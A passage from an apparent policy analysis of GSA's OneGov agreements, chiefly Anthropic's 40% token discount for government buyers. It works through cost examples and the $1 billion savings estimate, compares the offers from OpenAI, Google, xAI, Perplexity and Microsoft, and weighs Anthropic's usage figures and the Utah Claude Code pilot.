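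Staffing is a bigger obstacle than price for many of these governments. A federal department has security and privacy officials who can decide which product may hold which data, but a small town may have one IT employee or an outside contractor. That person would need to know whether school records, police files or benefit claims can go into Claude, and under which law. Claude for Government's FedRAMP High authorisation helps with the security question, but the town would still need to determine whether state privacy law allows the use and who has to check Claude's summary of a resident's file for mistakes.

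Governments may struggle to tell whether the money was well spent. According to an analysis by the non-profit Code for America, reported by Axios' *AI+ Government*, states have started many low-risk AI pilots but have not worked out how to measure their effects. A town can at least test Claude on one task, such as drafting planning letters, and compare the staff time saved with the monthly bill.

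## What agencies will pay, and the $1 billion savings estimate

The October agreement gives a town that has never bought Claude 40% off Anthropic's list price, but a federal agency that has been paying a promotional price of $1 will get its first substantial bill.

GSA had told agencies to expect prices to rise. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs its IT products office, said in August that OneGov prices "will eventually increase" but that the offers had already created significant value, Robles reported.

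### Working out a bill

Anthropic charges different prices for input and output tokens, and quotes both per million. Input includes the earlier conversation as well as the new question. With the discount, the bill for one model is:

bill = 0.6 × (millions of input tokens × input price + millions of output tokens × output price)

An agency that uses several models does this for each one and adds up the results.

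The list prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The discounted prices assume that the 40% discount applies to these list prices.

| Model | Input, list price | Output, list price | Input, 40% off | Output, 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $0.60 | $3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $1.20 | $6 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $2.40 | $12 |
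| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $4.80 | $24 |

Each model costs twice as much as the one above it, so moving a task from Opus to Sonnet saves an agency more than the GSA discount does. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens. Having Opus 5.5 read it would cost 50 cents at list price and 30 cents with the discount, plus the cost of the answer.

Other charges and discounts could change how much agencies save. Anthropic adds 10% to API prices when a customer requires processing to stay in the United States. If a government buyer has to pay that too, it gets 34% off the standard price instead of 40%. Web searches through the API cost $10 per thousand in addition to the tokens, and a discount on tokens may not cover them. Anthropic also takes 50% off large API jobs that do not need an immediate answer, such as sorting a backlog of forms. If the government's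 40% discount applied as well, those jobs would cost 30% of the standard price.

### A thousand office staff and fifty developers

Suppose an agency has 1,000 office staff who chat with Claude and 50 developers who run coding agents. They all work 20 days a month and use Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends starting with for most everyday work. The usage figures in this example are assumptions.

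In this example, each office worker asks ten questions a day. Each question takes 7,500 tokens of input, including attachments and earlier conversation, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Over a month of 20 working days, that comes to 1.5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens per person. At list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, this usage costs $10 per person, or $6 with the 40% discount.

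Coding agents use far more tokens. An agent works in steps, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a test, and at each step the software sends the model much of the session again. If a developer's agent takes 100 steps a day, with 100,000 tokens in and 2,000 out at each step, it uses 200 million input tokens and 4 million output tokens a month, which costs $880 at list price.

Most of that input is repeated text, and Anthropic charges much less for it if the software uses prompt caching, which stores the text for reuse. On Opus 5.5, storing text costs 25% more than ordinary input, but rereading it costs 5% of the ordinary price. If 90,000 of the 100,000 tokens at each step are repeated, the developer's monthly cost falls from $880 to $216.

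| Monthly bill for tokens | List price | 40% off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 office staff, Opus 5.5 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 50 developers, Opus 5.5, no caching | $44,000 | $26,400 |
| 50 developers, Opus 5.5, with caching | $10,800 | $6,480 |
| 50 developers, Fable 5.2, with caching | $19,800 | $11,880 |

Caching cuts the developers' bill by about three-quarters, much more than the discount does, but the 50 developers still cost more than the 1,000 office staff. If the agency has access to Fable 5.2 and the developers switch to it, the agency pays more with the discount than it would have paid for Opus at full price.

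With caching and Opus, the whole agency would pay about $150,000 a year for tokens, which is $100,000 less than the list price of $250,000. But under the $1 offer it would have paid $1, or $1,050 if the price was per user, so its spending rises by almost the full $150,000. The two offers are not fully comparable, because the $1 offer excluded Opus and the API. If the agency used Sonnet 5.5 instead of Opus, its new bill would be a little over half as large.

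Agencies may also have to pay seat fees. If Anthropic still charges government buyers its usual $20 a month for each Claude Enterprise seat, 1,050 seats would add $21,000 a month, which is more than the discounted tokens cost.

### The $1 billion estimate

Anthropic wrote that the discounts "are estimated to save the government $1 billion". It did not say who made the estimate, what period and which governments the estimate covers, or what price the savings are measured against.

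The $1 billion estimate is probably for savings against list prices over the 27 months of the agreement. To save that much at a 40% discount, governments would have to buy Claude usage worth $2.5 billion at list prices. They would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for it, or about $670 million a year. If the estimate covers a single year, they would pay $1.5 billion in that year.

That is a lot of money for one company's AI models. A total for federal spending on AI models would be the best comparison, but neither Anthropic nor GSA gave one alongside its figures. Some other numbers give a sense of scale:

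- Federal spending on IT of all kinds, including hardware, passed $82 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GSA (2026). GSA's OneGov page puts it at more than $100 billion a year. Claude would take roughly 0.7% to 0.8% of the total.
- The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts were worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract*. Governments would have to spend more than three times that maximum on Claude every year.
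- The Department of Transportation agreed to pay $89 million over five years for Google's office software, as FedScoop reported. It would take about 37 contracts of that size to reach $670 million a year.

The $1 billion savings estimate depends on agencies using Claude for much more than ordinary chat. If all 2.25 million federal civilian employees used Claude as much as the office staff in the example, agencies would spend about $162 million a year at the discounted price. Reaching the estimate would take additional usage equal to that of about 325,000 developers running agents with caching. The government would not need that many developers, because automated jobs can use just as many tokens.

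They would not have to do so immediately. If spending rose steadily from almost nothing, it would reach about $110 million a month by January 2029. State and local governments employ far more people than the federal government, so including them also makes the total easier to reach. AI use is growing quickly enough that $1 billion is possible, but the figure is a forecast of heavy use and does not guarantee anything about an individual agency's budget.

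The estimated savings could depend heavily on the baseline. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $60 a month for a Claude for Government seat. An agency that moves an office worker from that seat to $6 of tokens a month saves $54 a month, but only $4 of this comes from the 40% discount, and the rest comes from the switch from charging per seat to charging for tokens. Agencies would save $1 billion over 27 months if they moved about 690,000 such workers. If savings are measured against token list prices instead, reaching $1 billion would take 9.3 million workers. Compared with the $1 offer, the agreement saves those workers' agencies nothing.

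Large buyers might not have paid list price anyway, because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts with heavy users case by case. If agencies could have got 15% off by themselves, they would have saved $375 million on the same $2.5 billion of use without GSA's agreement, and the agreement saved them the other $625 million.

Another billion-dollar figure in the OneGov programme is easier to interpret. GSA (2025) announced "up to $1 billion in savings" from Amazon Web Services. On its OneGov page, GSA describes these savings as direct credits, available to federal civilian agencies until the end of 2028. GSA can count the credits as agencies use them.

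Anthropic's savings estimate may have started as part of its offer to GSA. In December 2025, GSA invited companies to propose OneGov discounts and asked for projected savings that were "clear & easy to understand". A company answering that request has an obvious reason to forecast high sales.

### How GSA counts savings

GSA's method for calculating OneGov savings is similar to the arithmetic above. A spokesperson described it to Washington Technology for *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA matches purchases in its sales data to a catalogue of OneGov discounts, subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price, and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it has no sales data, it adds savings that vendors report.

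GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance", meaning costs that agencies would otherwise have had. This is not a cut in spending, and no money returns to the Treasury. MeriTalk reported that officials said an earlier total of $800 million in savings had also come largely through cost avoidance.

By April 2026 the total was $1.1 billion, according to GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. AI deals accounted for most of the later totals:

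| Month in 2026 | OneGov savings since April 2025 | Part from AI deals |
|---|---|---|
| August | $1.62 billion | About $1.4 billion (86%) |
| September | $1.68 billion | About $1.4 billion (83%) |
| October | More than $1.8 billion | Apparently about $1.6 billion (up to 89%) |

The August figures come from Smeltzer, the September ones from GSA's announcement of its OpenAI agreement, and the October ones from Constantin. The non-AI portion appears to fall from about $280 million in September to $200 million in October, though a running total should not fall. Rounding alone could explain the drop, so small changes between months mean little.

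AI unsurprisingly dominates the savings total because a $1 price makes almost the whole list price count as a saving. If GSA counts each account, 1,000 Claude for Government accounts at the July price would add about $720,000 a year to that total, even if nobody logged in.

The method may also miss some savings. Smeltzer said agencies might have used OneGov prices to bargain for better deals on their own contracts, which GSA does not see. Robles noted that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a federal health agency, had negotiated technology discounts beyond OneGov.

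#### Use that nobody would have bought

The larger problem is that people buy more when the price falls. Suppose an agency would have bought $1 million of Claude at list price. With 40% off, it buys twice as much for $1.2 million. The agency has saved $800,000 by GSA's method, but it is spending $200,000 more than it would have without the discount.

The agency is still better off, because it saves $400,000 on the use it would have bought anyway. The extra use costs $600,000 and must be worth at least that much to the agency, since the agency chose to buy it. But it must be worth less than the $1 million list price, or the agency would have bought it without a discount. The extra use therefore adds a benefit of between nothing and $400,000, which puts the total benefit between $400,000 and GSA's figure of $800,000.

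For the same reason, savings from the $1 offers are even more doubtful. An agency that takes 60,000 accounts at $1 has shown almost nothing about how much it values them, since some of its staff may use Claude all day while others never open it. The $1.4 billion is best understood as the commercial value of what the AI companies supplied, not as money the government would otherwise have spent.

The agency might also have bought another product, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI has offered at 50% off since October. Claude's list price is therefore not the only price to compare with the discounted one.

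Washington Technology's commentary *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) compares the offers to the deep discounts that suppliers gave a family restaurant. The suppliers sold it single products at a loss because it then bought other things from them at a profit to them. A fair estimate of savings would subtract what agencies later pay because of the introductory discounts. GSA's method, as its spokesperson described it, doesn't do this.

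Under the earlier $1 offer, GSA could report nearly $100 in savings for every $100 of Claude use, valued at list price. Under the October agreement it can report only $40, so agencies would have to use two and a half times as much Claude for GSA to report the same savings. Reported savings also rise with spending, since each additional $400 million in savings means agencies pay Anthropic another $600 million. Judging the agreement therefore requires knowing how much agencies paid as well as how much they saved.

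### The case for and against paying by use

Consumption-based pricing "scales with actual use", according to GSA, so agencies don't pay for idle accounts. Wilkinson says it has rapidly replaced seat-based pricing in the private sector.

The 1,000 office staff in the example are light users, and would cost $6,000 a month by the token, compared with $60,000 at the July seat price. Token billing costs as much as a seat when a person uses $100 of tokens a month at list price, which is $60 after the discount. With caching, each developer would cost $130 a month after the discount, more than twice the seat price, although the limits on a seat might not have allowed that much work.

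The drawback is still that the bill is unpredictable. Tracy Woo of Forrester wrote that a few heavy users can turn successful adoption into "both a productivity win and a budgeting challenge". In the example, developers are fewer than 5% of the agency's users but account for about half of its token bill with caching, and four-fifths without it. A finance office that budgeted from the average user would badly underestimate the total if the software team grew.

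Gartner goes further, predicting in a June 2026 release cited by Wilkinson that AI coding costs will surpass the average developer's salary by 2028. At the discounted price, a developer paid $120,000 a year would need about 19 times the uncached use in the example for the AI costs to match their salary. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, so a single instruction can start far more billable work than one agent would do alone.

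*Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports a similar warning from the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey, the cost of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year, but companies' total bills are rising because use is growing faster. An agent uses five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot uses for a basic query. Federal agencies face this growth as their $1 contracts end.

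Blake also argues that today's commercial prices may have to rise because investors are subsidising them. A percentage discount would not protect agencies from an increase. So far, though, Anthropic's prices for its larger models have mostly fallen. Opus 5.5 is 73% cheaper than Opus 4.1, an older version that costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than the version before it. But Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, costs 25% more than Haiku 3.5. For most agencies, growth in use is a more immediate risk than a higher list price.

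### Keeping the bill under control

Agencies can limit that risk by forecasting their spending at the prices that will apply after the subsidies end and by setting hard spending limits, as McKinsey recommends. GSA also advises them to limit usage. Claude for Government includes spending controls, and Anthropic's API has tools for estimating the size of a request before sending it and for capping how much text Claude takes from a web page.

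For office staff, the default model probably matters most. If the 1,000 workers in the example start on Sonnet and switch to Opus only for difficult work, the agency can cut their $6,000 monthly bill by up to half. For software teams, the first thing to check is whether caching works.

A hard limit prevents overspending, but an agency that reaches it can lose the service. Suppose the agency budgets $6,480 a month for its developers, and someone makes a software change that stops the caching. The team would use up the month's money in about five working days. It could then stop work or ask for more money, which a federal agency may not have. Separate limits for each team, with a warning well before each limit, would at least keep the developers' usage from cutting off the office staff.

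A pilot can help an agency forecast its costs if it includes both office staff and people who use coding agents. A pilot with only office staff would provide almost no information about the cost of coding agents. The agency needs to measure the two groups separately, for long enough to see how use changes once people learn what Claude can do.

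## Competing offers from OpenAI, Google and xAI up to December 2026

An agency that finds Claude too expensive can order a rival product through GSA. OpenAI, like Anthropic, charges by the token, but it gives 50% off. In late November 2026 Google, xAI and the AI search company Perplexity were still charging less than 50 cents per agency, although all three offers end by 31 March 2027.

### OpenAI's September agreement

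OpenAI and GSA announced their new agreement on 10 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic's. It runs for 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, and began as soon as ChatGPT's $1 price ended. Buyers get 50% off the tokens they use, and GSA set no minimum order.

OpenAI also waived its standard licence fee of $15 per user a month (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). For light users of ChatGPT, this saves more than the token discount. For someone who uses $10 of tokens a month at list price, the total cost falls from $25 to $5, or 80%. For someone who uses $60 of tokens, it falls from $75 to $30, or 60%.

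The offer is open to all three branches of the federal government and to state, local and tribal governments, and GSA's buying page now also lists territories. OpenAI estimates that these governments employ about 23 million people, more than one million of whom already had access to ChatGPT. Some of those with access worked for states, including at Georgia's Department of Revenue, which OpenAI says cut the time it needs to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes.

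OpenAI also promises to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, the version of its cybersecurity platform for defenders, at half the commercial price. Government security teams can also request Daybreak Red, which is for advanced vulnerability research and testing whether an attack would work, at full price.

OpenAI offers usage estimates, spending controls and training to help agencies manage their bills. GSA also obtained most-favoured pricing, regular data on usage and savings, and a review after one year. Bot Mutiny's *GSA Announces OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) notes that GSA published neither a price per token nor the list price used to calculate the discount. By 30 October, Bot Mutiny had found no data on whether any agency had placed an order.

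It is unclear whether the discount covers ChatGPT models outside FedRAMP-authorised environments. GSA applies it to models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which implies that it covers others too. But Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, based partly on a document outlining the deal, describes the agreement as restricting access to authorised environments. If so, government buyers might have to wait for new models that private customers already have.

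It is also unclear whether the discount covers OpenAI models used through another company's cloud service. GSA lists "supported cloud marketplaces" among the ways to order, but OpenAI says on its sign-up page that the discount is limited to "eligible first-party usage". That probably means OpenAI's own products, including its coding tool Codex, wherever the agency buys them. An agency that uses OpenAI models through another company's service would need to ask whether it gets the discount.

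### Google keeps extending its offer

Google still charges each federal agency $0.47 for Gemini for Government, while OpenAI and Anthropic have moved to token pricing. Google has extended its offer twice.

GSA first described Google's Gemini offer as valid through 2026, but later listed its end date as 30 September. Google extended it in September, but only to 15 November. On 17 November, GSA updated its website to show another extension, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The offer now ends two months later than GSA first announced.

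It is also unclear from the public listing whether the extensions prolong access for agencies that signed up early or just give other agencies more time to order. In August 2026 GSA listed the price as covering 12 months of Gemini, and an agency that ordered in August 2025 had already used up its 12 months.

Google may be preparing a replacement for its $0.47 offer. In October it announced a version of Gemini for government services that uses AI agents, available in preview to federal, state and local governments. Will does not report a price for it or describe it as the offer's successor. Google declined to comment on the November extension.

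Until the end of February, Gemini is much cheaper than Claude or ChatGPT for ordinary office work. The 1,000 office staff in the earlier example would use $6,000 of discounted Claude tokens a month, or $24,000 from November to February. An agency could move their routine questions to Gemini for 47 cents and keep Claude for work where it is clearly better. The agency would have to retrain staff and might face a per-user bill in March.

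### xAI, Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta

xAI's offer has not changed. Federal agencies can get Grok for $0.42 each until 14 March 2027, and as of 25 November GSA listed no extension or new terms. The fee does not cover everything xAI sells to the government. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Grok AI to be used by US government* reported in 2025 that xAI also offered versions for higher security levels, at undisclosed prices.

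GSA called Grok's price the lowest to date when it announced the offer, but Perplexity soon undercut it with a price of $0.25 per agency until 31 March 2027. Perplexity's research tool answers questions with citations and can use several companies' AI models.

Microsoft's terms are harder to compare because it sells its AI assistant, Copilot, together with other software. GSA's August list shows Copilot as free for the first year, then discounted in a bundle with the Microsoft 365 office suite. FedScoop reports that Microsoft's OneGov agreement lasts 36 months, though GSA's list gives varying end dates for the individual discounts. An agency that already pays for Microsoft 365 may find Copilot the easiest product to adopt. Microsoft has made agencies a similar free offer before, for security upgrades that many later had to pay for.

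Meta has no comparable offer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) named Meta among the companies GSA was working with under OneGov, but neither of GSA's lists from August and November 2026 includes it. There is probably no discount to list because Meta's Llama models are free to download, though agencies that use them still have to pay for the computers that run them.

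### The offers compared

The table combines GSA's November list with the companies' announcements. Microsoft's terms come from the August list.

| Company and product | Price | End date | Eligible buyers | Security level | How to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | 40% off tokens | 31 January 2029 | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial | Claude for Government: FedRAMP High. Claude Enterprise: in process for Moderate | The Schedule, through a reseller |
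| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 50% off tokens, no user fee | 31 December 2028 | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial | ChatGPT Enterprise: FedRAMP Low in early 2026 | The Schedule; directly, through a reseller or through cloud marketplaces |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Federal | FedRAMP Low in early 2026; the package also includes cloud products at High | Reseller |
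| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | 14 March 2027 | Federal | No FedRAMP level listed | Reseller |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 | Federal | FedRAMP Low in early 2026 | GSA Advantage, GSA's online store |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year, then a combined discount with Microsoft 365 | Varies | Federal | No FedRAMP level listed | The Schedule |

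The three FedRAMP Low entries come from an early 2026 FedScoop report, and the companies may have obtained higher authorisations since. If they have not, Claude for Government has a large advantage with sensitive data. The claims examiners who summarise medical files in the earlier example could not switch from it to a product authorised only at Low, whatever its price.

Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, reported that the Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok, called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, had received accreditation at Impact Level 5, for sensitive unclassified data, on the Pentagon's AI platform. ChatGPT Mil came from a separate 2025 agreement and is intended for about three million personnel. Anthropic cannot compete for those users while the Pentagon excludes Claude.

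### Why 50% off can cost more than 40% off

Each discount comes off the company's own list price, so a bigger percentage does not guarantee a lower bill. Claude costs less for a task when:

0.6 × Claude's list cost < 0.5 × ChatGPT's list cost

With Claude at 40% off and ChatGPT at 50% off, Claude is cheaper only if its list cost for the task is less than about 83% of ChatGPT's (0.5 ÷ 0.6). If the list costs are equal, the agency pays 20% more for Claude.

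The list cost depends on the price of a token and the number of tokens the model uses. Two models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task because companies divide text into tokens differently and some models write longer answers. Many models also work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies generally bill for that text.

Suppose a department receives 10,000 public comments on a proposed rule and wants a short summary of each. Each comment, with the instructions, takes 5,000 input tokens, and each summary takes 500 output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens at list price. The announcements of OpenAI's agreement do not include token prices, so this example assumes a ChatGPT model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

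| | Claude, 500-token summaries | Claude, 600-token summaries | ChatGPT, 500-token summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $200 | $200 | $250 |
| Output | $100 | $120 | $125 |
| List cost | $300 | $320 | $375 |
| Cost after discount | $180 | $192 | $187.50 |
| Claude's list cost as a share of ChatGPT's | 80% | 85% | |

If the summaries are the same length, Claude is $7.50 cheaper despite its smaller discount. If Claude's summaries are each 100 tokens longer, ChatGPT is $4.50 cheaper.

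Neither difference would matter much here. If an employee paid $50 an hour spends a minute checking each summary, the checking costs about $8,300. A model whose summaries each take one second less to check saves about $140, far more than the difference between the two bills. The token price matters more for automated work that nobody checks individually, such as sorting millions of forms.

Seat fees could matter more than either company's discount for office chat. OpenAI has waived its fee, but Anthropic has not made clear whether government buyers still pay its usual $20 a month per seat for Claude Enterprise. If 1,000 people each used $10 of tokens a month at list prices, ChatGPT would cost $5,000 a month. Claude would cost $6,000 without the seat fee and $26,000 with it. The 83% rule applies only if neither company charges for seats.

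An agency can compare the two products by giving them the same sample of real work, then recording the tokens each uses and the time staff spend correcting the results. It should repeat the test when either company changes its models or list prices.

### Can agencies switch?

GSA argues that its agreements increase competition. When Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, announced the OpenAI agreement, she invited more AI companies to join OneGov. FedScoop reported that she has argued that agencies lose bargaining power when they buy separately.

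The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal staffing policy, is the best example of what GSA intends. In September 2026, OPM's employees could use ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude, and more than 70% actively used at least one. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wanted to keep several tools so that staff could switch to the best one and vendors would "compete for our business every day" (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*).

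OPM had blocked Claude in February after President Trump's order and restored it within seven months. But Starr spoke when Claude still cost $1, and keeping four tools was easy while they were nearly free. Two are now priced by use, and OPM has not explained how it will divide its work among the four.

The new pricing could help agencies respond to price increases. An agency that pays only for tokens can keep a second company's product available at almost no cost, and move work to it when the first company raises its price.

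Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor, doubts that agencies will use this freedom. She told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. In her March paper, she advised agencies to "build the capacity to walk away" before the cheap offers ended, and predicted that they would lose their bargaining power at renewal.

How easily an agency can switch AI vendors depends on what it has built. OPM's staff have used AI to create internal dashboards and rewrite a system for the contact centres that serve retired federal workers. These projects need not tie OPM to a vendor, because ordinary code, unlike a tool that calls Claude for every task, keeps running whichever model wrote it.

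The renewals so far give Tillipman's prediction mixed support. GSA obtained discounts of 50% and 40% for more than two years without promising to buy anything, so it still had some bargaining power. But nobody has published what large private customers pay, so it is impossible to tell how good these discounts are.

Competition over the headline price seems weaker than in 2025, when each new offer matched or undercut the one before, from $1 down to $0.25. In 2026 Anthropic had nearly seven weeks to respond to OpenAI's 50% discount, and offered 40%. It may have thought that agencies would pay more for Claude, or that its list prices were already low enough. The two discounts end a month apart, so GSA can negotiate with both companies at once in late 2028.

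Mike Horton, the former AI official at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that an agency needs a contract written around its own work, and that governmentwide agreements make it harder to hold a vendor to account because GSA is in between. Lawrence Hale of GSA replied that his agency negotiates prices and terms but does not act as a middleman for support. An anonymous source involved in vendors' talks with GSA agreed that agencies with a problem "call us; they don't call GSA". Agencies can also write their own requirements into an order, although a small agency may have little influence over a company the size of OpenAI.

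### Does OneGov favour large companies?

Supplying an AI model to whole departments for less than a dollar takes a lot of money, because the company has to pay for the computing itself and may never recover the cost if agencies leave when the offer ends. OpenAI, Google and xAI can afford that risk more easily than a new company can.

GSA's selection criteria also favour established sellers. In its December 2025 update, GSA asked for offers on products that were already available and "broadly used", a requirement that a new company with few customers would find hard to meet. FedRAMP authorisation is a further obstacle, though GSA has given AI companies priority in the review.

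GSA answers that small businesses will still have plenty of work. It requires the large software makers to show that they offer meaningful opportunities to small firms, for example in integration, cybersecurity and technical support. It also lets a company without its own Schedule contract take part through a company that has one. These measures help small firms that provide services around Claude or ChatGPT more than they help small firms with competing models.

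In October 2026, 18 months after OneGov began, GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, (US)AI, which has no connection with GSA's USAi platform. The Maryland company will offer discounts on software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028, according to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

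## Anthropic's usage figures and the press coverage

When Anthropic announced the October agreement, it published some evidence on how many governments use Claude and whether it has helped them. It gave three adoption figures and a list of cases, most of which do not name the government involved.

### Growth from an unknown starting point

Anthropic said about 500 US federal, state and local government organisations used Claude. It also said that weekly active users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It gave no starting number for either increase.

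Anthropic's figure of 500 counts organisations, but the company did not define the term. A department might count once, or once for each of its bureaus, and a town with three accounts might count the same as HHS. The total could also include governments that pay nothing, since Anthropic gives free credits to governments in its cyber defence programme. Many of the 500 probably did not buy through OneGov. In May 2026 GSA had counted only about 120 orders across all the AI companies' offers, though one order can cover a department with many parts.

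The eightfold figure is for the number of people using Claude. On the usual definition of an active user, someone who asks Claude one question in a week counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The increase could be from 500 people to 4,000, or from 50,000 to 400,000. In a federal civilian workforce of about 2.25 million, 4,000 users would make Claude a minor product and 400,000 would make it a major one.

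February is also a hard month to measure growth from, because on the 27th President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. If Anthropic counted from early February, Claude for Government grew eightfold despite losing HHS and other users for part of the spring. If it counted from the very end of the month, some of the growth may be those users coming back.

Anthropic did not say what its 20-fold figure measures. If it measures tokens, a small number of people could account for most of the growth. In the earlier cost example, a developer running a coding agent uses 120 times as many tokens as an office worker, so an agency with 1,000 such office workers would reach 20 times its original usage by adding about 160 such developers. Usage was probably also low to begin with, because a year before the announcement the $1 offer was little more than two months old and HHS had not yet given Claude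 to all its staff.

Federal agencies could get Claude for $1 during most of this growth, so the figures are weak evidence of how much they will use it when they pay by the token. The number of weekly users in November 2026, the first full month after the $1 offer ended, would be better evidence.

Utah has disclosed more useful figures, though for a rival product, Google's Gemini. *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to state legislators (Dodge, 2025), reported 7,500 active users and 146,000 interactions in four weeks. That is about 19 interactions per user, or roughly one each working day, so many employees were using Gemini, but most probably didn't use it very much.

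GSA could publish similar numbers for Claude, but its buying page, updated on 25 November, gives only the price, end date and eligible buyers. FedScoop wrote in August that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but it did not give separate figures for each. GSA's count of 3.4 million covers access, not use.

### The Utah pilot

Utah was the only government that Anthropic named in its list of cases. In early 2026 the state's Division of Technology Services gave Claude Code to 34 developers in ten agencies for four weeks. Alan Fuller, the state's chief information officer, and Christian Napier, its director of AI, discussed the results in *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, an interview that Anthropic paid the news site Axios to run.

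The division surveyed the developers just after the launch and again at the end.

| Developers' answer | Share | People, if all 34 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working setup within 30 minutes | 80% | About 27 |
| Had a "magic moment", or early success, within an hour | 77% | About 26 |
| Saved at least 20 hours over the four weeks | 71% | 24 |
| Saved more than 40 hours | 29% | 10 |

The first two percentages do not quite fit 34 people, since 27 of 34 is 79% and 26 of 34 is 76%. They do fit 24 and 23 people out of 30, so four developers may have skipped the first survey.

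Napier called the result a "25% time-reclaimed metric". A full-time developer works about 160 hours in four weeks, so 25% is 40 hours, and only ten developers reported saving more than that. A cautious estimate, in which those ten saved 40 hours each, the next 14 saved 20 and the other ten saved none, gives an average of 20 hours, or 12.5% of working time. The real average of their answers must be higher, but the published results do not show by how much.

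The survey also relied on the developers' own estimates of how much time Claude Code had saved, so each of them had to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. Neither official mentioned a comparison group. It is unclear how the division chose the 34 developers, and volunteers who already liked AI tools might have given more favourable answers than a random group.

Four weeks is too short to find out whether the new code will be expensive to maintain. Napier himself warned in Government Technology's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah* that developers can easily use such tools irresponsibly and "build really buggy solutions". Any hours Utah later spends fixing bugs would reduce the savings.

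Government Technology gives the number of agencies as 11. It says in its introduction that the pilot saved 40 hours of work, but doesn't mention there that this applied to fewer than a third of the developers. Napier puts the share at 30% in the accompanying video.

A larger British trial makes Utah's results more believable. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 departments saved almost an hour a day with AI coding assistants, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. That is a little under 20 hours in four weeks, close to the cautious average for Utah. But the tools were different. ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google* (2025) dates the British trial to between November 2024 and February 2025, a year before Utah's, and coding agents improved a lot between the two trials.

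Almost nine in ten of the developers also saw their role shifting from carrying out tasks towards directing work. Napier said they found the work more satisfying and felt more confident about complex projects. Fuller said some of the state's own AI team had been sceptical of coding agents at first.

Utah's technology leaders then recommended Claude Code for the state's developers in general. I give that recommendation more weight than the percentages because they would have to deal with the results. However, they made it in an advertisement. Utah does not appear to have published the survey questions or a full report.

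### The unnamed cases

The other cases in Anthropic's list are harder to check because the company did not identify the governments.

A state's chief information officer said that Claude helped the team respond to a ransomware attack in 8 minutes instead of the usual two to three days, which is at least 360 times faster. The two times may not cover the same work, since identifying the infected machines takes much less time than restoring them. An incident log would show what the team had finished after 8 minutes.

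A federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and patch a vulnerability that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. This took about two days, and human testers had missed the flaw the month before. Since the agency has fixed the flaw, it could confirm this account without endangering the system. A fair comparison would also need to include how long the human testers spent, whether they examined the same parts of the system, and how many false alarms Mythos raised.

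**Code migration.** A state developer moved nearly 900 API methods (functions that other software can call) to a new framework in two days. The state had expected the project to take a month. Two eight-hour days allow about a minute per method, so the developer probably relied on automated tests instead of reading every change, and the test results would be the first thing to ask for.

The migration may well have been part of the Utah pilot. In Anthropic's May 2026 webinar, *Claude Code for State and Local Governments*, an employee said that users in that pilot had completed a month's work in two days by modernising old APIs. If this was the same project, Anthropic's list contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

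Two more cases involve existing agency software. A state IT director used Claude Code to document 12 old code repositories, mapping 467 database tables and flagging 27 risks. Those numbers measure how much Claude produced, but judging the work would also require knowing how many of the 27 risks were real. A cybersecurity professional at "a major agency" found and patched bugs in financial systems, but Anthropic gave no numbers for that case.

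The lack of names is understandable for the security cases, because agencies have good reasons not to publicise weaknesses in their systems. The reason for keeping a state anonymous is less clear when the work is a routine code migration.

### What governments have published themselves

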